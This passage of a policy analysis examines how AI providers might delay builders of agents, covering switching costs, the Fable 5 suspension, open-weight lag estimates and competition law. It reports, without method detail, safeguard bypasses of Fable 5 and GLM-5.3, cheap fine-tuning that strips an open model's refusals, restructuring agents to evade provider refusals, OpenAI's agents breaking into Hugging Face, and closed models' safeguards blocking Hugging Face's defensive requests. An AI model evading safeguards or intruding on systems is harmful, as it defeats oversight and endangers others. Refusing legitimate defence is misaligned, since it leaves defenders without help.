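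Private negotiations matter most for pacing, so the table could miss real cases of it. A provider could persuade a bank to spend another three months testing its agent, perhaps in return for early access to the next model, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. OpenAI's partner programme for cyber products, in which its engineers help validate builders' products, might delay some of them in this way.

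The record is also biased in the other direction, because providers have good reason to publicise caution about their own models. Announcing that a model is too dangerous for general release also advertises how capable it is. The restrictions on Mythos and Astra were therefore likely to become public, whereas a quiet request to one builder was not. As a result, the record probably covers providers' caution about their own new models much better than any caution about other people's agents.

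## How easily builders move to another model

When Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude, it offered customers a discount on Gemini, and when Anthropic blocked OpenCode, some subscribers moved to OpenAI. A provider can slow builders only as long as they would rather comply than leave. A builder who leaves has to connect the agent to another model, get it to work as well as it did before, and replace anything that only the old provider offered. These tasks differ widely in difficulty.

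### Changing the connection

Connecting to a different model is usually the easiest part of switching. A model gateway such as OpenRouter accepts requests in one format and translates them for whichever provider runs the chosen model. A builder who already uses a gateway can switch providers by changing the model's name in a settings file. The gateway also handles differences in how providers format their responses. For example, OpenAI's older interface returns a tool call's arguments as a string that the harness has to parse, while Anthropic's returns them as structured data.

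Some providers do the translation themselves. Google and Anthropic have both offered addresses that accept requests written for OpenAI's interface, so a builder can keep OpenAI's software library and change only the address, the key and the model's name. But a translation may leave out features that the two interfaces don't share. In 2025 Anthropic recommended its version mainly for testing, and it did not support prompt caching. Without caching, input for the fifty-step agent from the discussion of rate limits would cost $11.80 instead of $1.11, so a builder who kept using Anthropic's model would soon want to write code for Anthropic's own interface.

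Agent kits can make switching models a small change. Strands Agents makes an open-source kit for building agents, and the code in its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* passes the model to the agent as one argument, alongside the tools and instructions.

Even a move between two models from the same company can require more than changing the model name in the code. The shutdown of o3 on 11 December also covers GPT-5 and four related models, and requests that name any of them will then fail. Ten days before the deadline, TecAdmin (2026), a website for system administrators, said a new name was enough for most code but listed several exceptions. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do not accept the "minimal" level of reasoning effort that GPT-5 accepted. An agent that calls tools through the older Chat Completions API has to move to the Responses API to use Terra. With Luna, the cheapest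 of the replacements, it can stay on the older API only if reasoning is turned off.

Switching models can also change what a builder pays. Terra, which OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5 mini, costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token, though Luna costs less than GPT-5 mini did. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for o3 from GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol, so a builder who prepared early may have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommends.

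Much of the material around an agent is easy to move to another provider. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) sorts a programmer's files by how easily they move. Source code, tests, prompts and AGENTS.md (a file of standing instructions for coding agents) move easily, but memory held in a provider's account and automations built on one platform do not. Tools fall in between because several coding agents support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, but each has its own configuration format.

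### Getting the same performance back

An agent may run badly on a new model because its builder has adjusted the harness to the old one. Builders write prompts partly to correct a particular model's mistakes. If the old model tends to stop too early, the builder adds a line telling it to keep going, and that line might make the new one carry on after the job is done. A model may also fail more often when it edits files in a format it knows less well. OpenAI trained its coding models to edit files by writing patches in a particular format, whereas Anthropic's text-editing tool replaces one exact string with another.

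When a builder switches models, a small drop in accuracy at each step adds up over a long run. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time with the model its builder tuned it for, and 99% of the time with a new one. If the errors are independent, the share of fifty-step runs without a mistake falls from about 78% (0.995⁵⁰) to 61% (0.99⁵⁰). A builder who compared single answers from the two models would probably not notice the difference.

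How a harness handles context can matter far more than this. The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules and goal by playing. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so poorly on it. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

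OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it. Sol also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, which helps to explain why the change was so large. Both features are settings in OpenAI's Responses API, so the company had a commercial reason to publicise the result.

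ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, then found a larger gap with GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games that ARC Prize does not publish. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort and the cost of each test to the nearest thousand dollars.

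| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

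Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different effort levels, but the gap at maximum effort is almost as large. Even Astra's lowest score with the Provider Adapter was higher than its best with the Standard harness, and it came at lower cost.

A builder who moves to Astra with a harness that saves only visible notes may get much worse results than the model can produce, and could wrongly conclude that the old model was better. A builder who relies on OpenAI's context management will lose it by moving to another company's model, because that model can't use OpenAI's hidden reasoning. An agent that changed models halfway through a job would have to continue from whatever its harness had saved in readable form.

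But the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to switch models. Astra played in both harnesses, so the results don't show how an agent designed around OpenAI's features would do with Claude or Gemini. They also don't show that a builder needs those features to get such a score. Strands reached 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 on 25 public games by keeping the memory in ordinary files. Its harness wrote every board to a log, which another company's model could also read. Claude searched the log and wrote 734 scripts of its own.

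NVIDIA got a perfect score on the public games using Opus 5 and AVO, a research harness with persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the agent is stuck. Both companies mention ARC Prize's score of about 30% for Opus 5 alone. ARC Prize used its unpublished games, so the gap reflects differences in both the tests and the harness, and NVIDIA warns against treating it as a measure of what AVO contributed. Still, these results suggest that a provider who tests a model in a minimal harness can badly underestimate what a builder will get out of it.

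NVIDIA also ran something closer to a switching test. It paired AVO with GPT-5.6 Sol on some of the harder games and compared levels that both Sol and Opus reached. Sol was faster in several cases, while Opus needed fewer moves. One harness could therefore work with two companies' models, but NVIDIA calls the results preliminary and gives no overall score for Sol. In tests of VISTA, an earlier harness that influenced NVIDIA's interface, Opus 5 ran through Claude Code and Sol through Codex, so each model stayed in its own developer's harness.

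Builders therefore have some choice about how hard it will be to leave. They can get a good agent quickly by turning on the provider's settings, but they may have to rebuild part of it if they move later. Keeping memory in their own files and testing the agent on several models takes more work at the start but reduces what they lose in a move. IDC expects this trade-off to shape the market for coding tools, since OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX can each develop a model and a harness together. If they do, each provider's model may work best with features that only that provider has, which would make outside builders more dependent on the provider and easier for it to slow down.

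### Replacing what only one provider offers

Engineering work cannot always make up for losing a model. In April 2026, a security firm that lost access to Mythos Preview could not have replaced it by rewriting prompts, because no other model on general sale was as good at finding software flaws. A firm with verified access to one provider's cyber models must also apply separately to another provider, and the review may take longer than connecting the new model.

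Features on the provider's servers are easier to replace, but the builder may have to recreate a lot of them. An agent on OpenAI's Agents API would need a new harness, browser, scheduler and place to run code if it moved. Cursor's users would have faced a smaller version of this problem if OpenAI had ended its contract with Cursor. Popular AI found that a developer's own OpenAI key did not cover Cursor's automatic model selection, command-line tool or API, as well as the autocomplete and cloud agents mentioned earlier. Cursor itself had less at risk because OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its user traffic.

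Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. The builder owns the training examples, but the adjusted weights stay with the provider. According to TecAdmin, a fine-tuned version of GPT-5 or o3 will stop working on the same day as the original. The builder can take the examples to another provider or an open-weight model, but then has to pay for training and test the result again. Staying with OpenAI may not be easier, because it is closing its self-service fine-tuning.

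### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Builders using Fable 5 suddenly needed another model on 12 June 2026, when the US export order cut off their access three days after its release. The order barred only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

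The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic later repeated the tasks with other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its models back on sale. If its tests were sound, the suspension did little to keep this ability from anyone, since builders could get it from several other models.

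Willison (2026), a developer, was sending Fable a greeting about once a minute when it stopped answering. Its last reply came just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and a minute later he received an error that named Opus 4.8 as the model to use instead. A builder could make that switch by changing one setting, without a new contract or interface. According to OutlierKit, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers several companies' models, withdrew Fable the same day.

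There is little public evidence of what other builders did for the next 18 days. Some presumably went back to Opus 4.8 and others tried OpenAI's or Google's models, but nobody seems to have counted them. The episode was also only a mild test of how easily builders can switch, because they had used Fable for just three days and most of them probably still had working settings for an older model. A suspension a year after launch would have affected many more agents that depended on Fable.

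Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Anthropic sent these to Opus 4.8. Some builders' agents therefore switched to a weaker model for some steps without the builders choosing it. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. Customers who rented the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft regained access slightly later than Anthropic's direct customers.

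### Using several models and leaving one

DoorDash, the food delivery company, was using Fable in its automatic code reviewer by 6 July. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test* describes how the reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and harder work to Fable. On DoorDash's own benchmark, this pair did better and cost less than the combination of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 the company had been using.

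DoorDash had replaced one of Anthropic's models for the easy work but still relied on Anthropic for the hard work. If Anthropic had closed DoorDash's account, the reviewer would have lost the part that was probably hardest to replace. A company that uses many models, each for a different job, may still have no ready substitute for any of them.

In 2025 surveys, many companies used several AI models, but few had recently switched providers. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers, and 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. That summer another investor, Menlo Ventures, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers. Only 11% had switched providers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing.

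Both firms have a financial interest in the results of their own surveys, since Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI. The samples are small, and both surveys predate many of the agents discussed here. A low switching rate is also hard to interpret, since builders may stay because leaving is difficult or because they are happy with what they have. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business use had fallen from 50% to 25% since the end of 2023. This suggests that a provider can lose market share quickly even if few customers move existing systems, because new projects can start with a different model.

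OpenRouter's data shows what builders do rather than what they say they do. In December 2025, it published a study of 100 trillion tokens with Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors. Most groups of new users drifted away from a model within months. But about 40% of the people who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it five months later, even though OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a name. The study suggests that users stay with the first model that does their particular job well, even when connecting to another is easy.

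Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports from more recent OpenRouter figures that open-weight models received 60% of token requests from the United States in August 2026, and that most of these models were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service made for switching between models, so they probably switch more readily than other builders. The figure also leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own servers.

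A model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. According to the congressional report that Uren discusses, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that ratio, the cheaper models could process 60% of the tokens and receive under 5% of the money (60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 30) ≈ 0.048). If the closed models cost only five times as much, the share would be 23%. Builders may be moving large amounts of simple work to open-weight models while still paying closed providers for difficult work.

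The most direct estimate of how long a move takes comes from DoorDash, in the same congressional investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, used Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to non-trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

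DoorDash had a reason to tell a suspicious committee that it could leave Chinese models quickly, so the six-month figure is more believable than the claim about immediate moves. The estimate concerns open-weight models, but replacing a closed one would involve much of the same work on prompts, tests and surrounding software. A large agent with many tools is probably more like the embedded system than like a program that summarises emails.

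### Training a model on open weights

A builder can also replace a closed model with an open-weight one, which it can download, train further on examples from its own work, and run on servers it chooses. A builder mostly has to fit its harness to a closed model, but it can also train an open-weight model inside the harness, so that the model learns to use the harness's tools and formats. This gives the builder another way to address performance lost in the switch, though it needs training data, computing power and people who know how to use both.

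Anysphere built Cursor's coding model, Composer 2, from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. It sold Composer 2 as its own model, and the public learned about the base model only after an independent developer identified it. Moonshot couldn't have shut down Composer 2 by revoking an API key. A business can keep using weights it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

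Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered only "limited flexibility". Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything.

None of the five levers works on these systems, since no provider stands between the builder and the model. The builder also becomes responsible for safeguards. DoorDash says it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping checks. A careless or malicious builder can omit such checks or weaken the model's own safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees reported that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a new open-weight model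 from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

Builders who use open-weight models can still face outside pressure. The House committees found that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cited reports that the Chinese government has considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits could prevent builders from getting newer versions, though they could keep using the ones they had.

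American politics may have a quicker effect. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models* quotes the committees' finding that Anysphere "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk", though this does not commit it to dropping them. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, which would matter to SpaceX, a major government contractor. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* adds that the Trump administration is considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of such models.

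If Anysphere replaces Kimi, it can reuse its training examples, tests and knowledge of what worked, but it will still have to train and test a model again. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the list that the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones, so it might be weaker than Kimi. Anysphere could also use SpaceX's Grok models, which Cursor has helped to train. A smaller company that built its product on Kimi would probably have to accept a weaker American base or go back to renting a closed model.

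## How long one provider, or all of them, could delay builders

When a provider refuses to serve a kind of agent, the builder can get around the refusal, switch to a rival provider, or switch to an open-weight model. The refusal delays the builder only as long as the quickest of these options takes.

### A simple upper estimate

Let *E* be the time it takes to get round the refusal, *R* the wait until a willing rival sells an equally able model, *O* the wait until an equally able open-weight model exists, and *M* the time it takes to move the agent. The delay is then

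*D* = min(*E*, *R* + *M*, *O* + *M*).

For any given values, this is an upper estimate, because any route it leaves out, such as using a weaker model, could only shorten the delay. The values are uncertain, however. The examples below assume that moving takes 14 days, which suits a new or simple agent. DoorDash estimates that moving takes up to six months when the model is embedded in a larger system. If so, even one provider could delay such a system by that long.

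These estimates assume for now that nobody can get round the refusal. If one provider refuses and a rival already sells an equal model, the delay is 14 days. If the provider has the best model, the builder must also wait for a rival to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on this index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Adding that wait to the 14 days gives a total delay of about 63 days.

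The seven weeks are only a rough estimate of how long a refused builder would wait. The wait would be shorter if the refusal came halfway through a model's time at the top, and longer if the next leading model came from the same company. A model can also be much further ahead in one skill than in general. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both models' gains among the largest it had seen. A lead over the trend can therefore be much longer than the wait for the next strong rival.

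If every closed provider refuses, the builder has to wait for a comparable open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If four months is counted as 120 days, the delay is 134 days.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag uses a generous definition of catching up. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models.

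In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different index and dated each open-weight model from the day its weights came out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. A builder who needed that score and had been refused by every closed provider since Fable 5.1 came out would have waited 64 days. By 3 December no open-weight model had passed Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to a company that can't use Chinese models.

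The lag seems to be longer for cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But agents have to follow a plan over many steps, so the longer lag may be the better guide for them. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

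The lag could grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because their developers are losing access to rented chips and American providers are making distillation harder. If so, detection delays builders both by slowing evasion and, because it hinders distillation, by lengthening the wait for open weights.

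The table adds 14 days for moving to each estimate of the wait and counts a month as 30 days.

| Who refuses | Source of the wait | Wait in days | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, with an equal rival on sale | Assumption | 0 | 14 |
| One provider, with no equal rival yet | Median time at the top of Epoch's index | 49 | 63 |
| All closed providers | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 | 78 |
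| All closed providers | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 120 | 134 |
| All closed providers | Epoch AI, stricter definition | 180 | 194 |
| All closed providers, cyber work | AISI, July 2026 | 120–210 | 134–224 |
| All closed providers, cyber work | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 180–210 | 194–224 |
| All closed providers | Tom's Hardware, possible future lag | 270 | 284 |

An open model that equals a closed one on benchmarks may still be less useful in practice. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi treats benchmark scores as an upper limit on an open model's practical worth and points out that GLM-5.2 can't process images. An agent that works by looking at a screen could not switch to it, whatever its score.

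More importantly, the lag applies only to agents that need the newest models. The remaining wait for a good enough open model is the lag minus the time since closed models first became good enough, or zero if that time is longer than the lag. With a four-month lag, an agent that needs abilities that closed models gained three months ago has to wait 30 days, and one that could have run on last year's models doesn't have to wait. Many new kinds of agent are probably in the second group, because what is new about them is their memory, tools or permissions. The factory purchasing agent might run well on open weights that anyone can download today. If so, a refusal by every closed provider would delay it by only the 14 days it takes to switch.

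### How evasion shrinks the delay

The platform whose virologists lost access to Claude regained it within days. If *E* is five days, every figure in the table falls to five days.

Not every builder will evade a joint refusal, so the average delay depends on how many do. If 20% get round it in five days and the rest wait 134, the average is about 108 days (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 134). If half get round it, the average is about 70 days. These averages are misleading for crime, because the people most determined to do harm will also try hardest to get back in. They are less misleading for pacing, which is aimed at ordinary companies.

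But ordinary companies may be able to get around a refusal without lying. Suppose every provider stopped accepting tool definitions for making payments. The factory could have its agent write a shopping list and let a conventional program pay for the items, a change that might take an afternoon. The provider would see only an agent that writes lists. The longer delays in the table therefore apply mostly when providers withhold a model, and much less when they try to withhold an ability that a harness can supply.

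### Whether four months is long enough to matter

One reading is that such delays are too short. Shavit and colleagues proposed three years ago that builders test whether an agent suits its task, and no provider yet demands the results. At that pace, institutions will not write and adopt a testing standard in 134 days. The delay also makes each new ability arrive later, but new abilities keep arriving at the same rate. When the delay ends, builders are running open-weight models, on which none of the five levers works.

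The other reading is that a few months are valuable to people who are ready to use them. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

For many agents, testing needn't take long. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 needs about 3,000 runs without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 25 minutes a run and 16 runs at a time, the fifty-step agent from the discussion of rate limits would finish these runs in a little over three days, and the model would cost about $4,800. Even the 14-day delay would leave time for this if the builder already had a realistic imitation of the suppliers and bank accounts that the agent deals with. Memory is harder to test. An agent meant to remember four months of work would need the whole 134 days for a single full trial.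 Loading it with an invented history would be faster, but the tester might miss errors that build up slowly.

Repairing software also takes about four months. By convention, a researcher who finds a security flaw keeps it secret for 90 days. If a patch appears sooner, the researcher instead keeps the flaw secret until about 45 days after the patch. A flaw patched just before the 90 days end would therefore become public roughly 135 days after its discovery, which is almost exactly the delay in the main example. A delay of 14 or 63 days would often end before users had installed the patch.

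### What defenders did with the Mythos delay

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gives some idea of how defenders use such a delay. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers roughly the first six weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, did much worse. Of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to their maintainers by 22 May, 75 had patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

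In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking to be trusted without releasing details. He also denies that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism in its report, where it explained that most of the 90-day windows were still open and that secrecy protects users. But VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and still found many discrepancies. Bulk updates left misleading dates in the ledger, which make it hard to tell how much defenders repaired in time.

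Patching was limited more by a shortage of people than of time. Companies that used Anthropic's security product on their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. A longer restriction would have helped volunteer maintainers only if someone had also provided more people to help them.

The delay ended in August. On the 14th, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards and let selected security partners try it. Zhipu then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The release came between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, close to the estimate of 134 days.

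It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos. In a test that Anthropic ran on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). GLM-5.3 compares less well on Epoch's broader index. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that comparable models "have now arrived", and used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3, but anyone with the weights can repeat the work.

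Patches didn't always remove the danger either. In October, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A delay used for patching therefore has to last until users have the update.

### Why providers rarely refuse together

A joint refusal works only while every capable provider takes part. If Anthropic and OpenAI refuse an agent but Google sells it an equally capable model, the delay is 14 days again. The more providers refuse, the more the last one gains by selling. For example, one kind of agent might bring four providers $250,000 a day each. A provider that refuses alone gives up its $250,000 a day and gives the public a two-week delay. If all four refuse, any one of them could start selling again and earn up to $1 million a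 day.

Rivals moved quickly in earlier disputes. OpenAI courted OpenCode's users within days of Anthropic's block, and it renewed its own contract with Cursor after threatening to leave. When a US order took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described an opening for Chinese developers and new doubts about the reliability of American AI. Builders who share those doubts will keep a second model ready, which lowers *M* and makes each refusal less effective than the last.

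Providers also disagree about the open-weight models that would end a joint refusal. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes an open letter from Nvidia's chief executive against restricting open models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not sign at first, but Google and OpenAI signed the next day.

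### Competition law and the worry about exclusion

The law usually allows a provider to refuse a customer on its own, but an agreement among providers to refuse the same customer may be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long treated some joint boycotts as illegal without weighing their benefits, and they judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty contains a similar ban, but exempts an agreement that improves production or promotes technical progress if consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains.

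In the United States, a sincere concern for safety is not enough to justify an agreement between competitors to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that an industry can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A court could reject an agreement not to sell models to builders of long-running agents for the same reason, because its purpose would be to stop providers from competing for those customers.

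Companies have also used safety arguments to keep out a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit faced a proposal to approve cheaper plastic conduit in a widely used American safety code. They said plastic was a fire hazard, and they recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal. It narrowly failed. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from competition law for this.

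AI providers could delay small builders by agreeing on a standard that required expensive tests, long track records or the provider's own harness. A two-person company would find it hard to meet a standard that the providers' own agents could pass easily. Zhipu raised a similar complaint when it launched GLM-5.3. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them, Baptista and Chen reported. Zhipu was promoting its own product, but an incident in July supports its argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, according to @IT. It defended itself with one of Zhipu's models instead.

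Some forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Providers can support a common test, publish the criteria, and let each company decide independently what to do with the results. They can let outsiders help write the test and appeal if they fail it. They can also jointly ask governments for a binding rule, and US law generally protects such requests even if the rule would hurt the providers' rivals. For national defence purposes, the Defense Production Act allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them legal protection against competition claims. Each of these options takes longer than a private agreement, so it is harder to arrange within a four-month lag.

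### What providers share and what they have proposed

The main channel between the companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A warning that a certain harness defeats safeguards could lengthen *E* for everyone who tries it. But sharing information doesn't commit any member to refuse a customer, and SpaceX and the Chinese developers were not members then.

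In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed. At the end of the month, six technology companies, including all three main providers, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

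The specific promises covered evaluators, auditors and controls within each company. Coordination on pace was still only a proposal, and it concerned how fast companies develop models. An auditor inside Anthropic might learn a lot about the next Claude but nothing about the memory and bank account that a builder attaches to the current one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a separate, voluntary White House framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but leaves out open ones.

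### Laws on who may use a model

A law that bound every provider would remove much of the problem, because no provider would gain by allowing what the others restricted, or need a private agreement with them. Existing laws mostly concern who the customer is. American companies may not serve people and organisations under US sanctions, or most customers in places such as Iran and North Korea, so providers have to screen for them. The export order of June 2026 went much further for two models, but it too was based on nationality, regardless of what an agent did.

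In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader requirement that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models with dangerous potential. The proposal covered rented computing, not access to a finished model. The department had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order behind its AI provisions in January 2025.

Newer AI laws regulate the model's developer. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but not to vet builders. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its voluntary code of practice mentions limiting API access to vetted users as one way to do so. A European regulator could perhaps use this to press for verified access to a dangerous model, the kind of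 restriction that builders find hardest to get around. To cover the purchasing agent, a law would have to address its use of the payment account and the nights it runs unsupervised. The law would also have to bind the builder as well as the provider, since the builder could otherwise avoid it by downloading a model.
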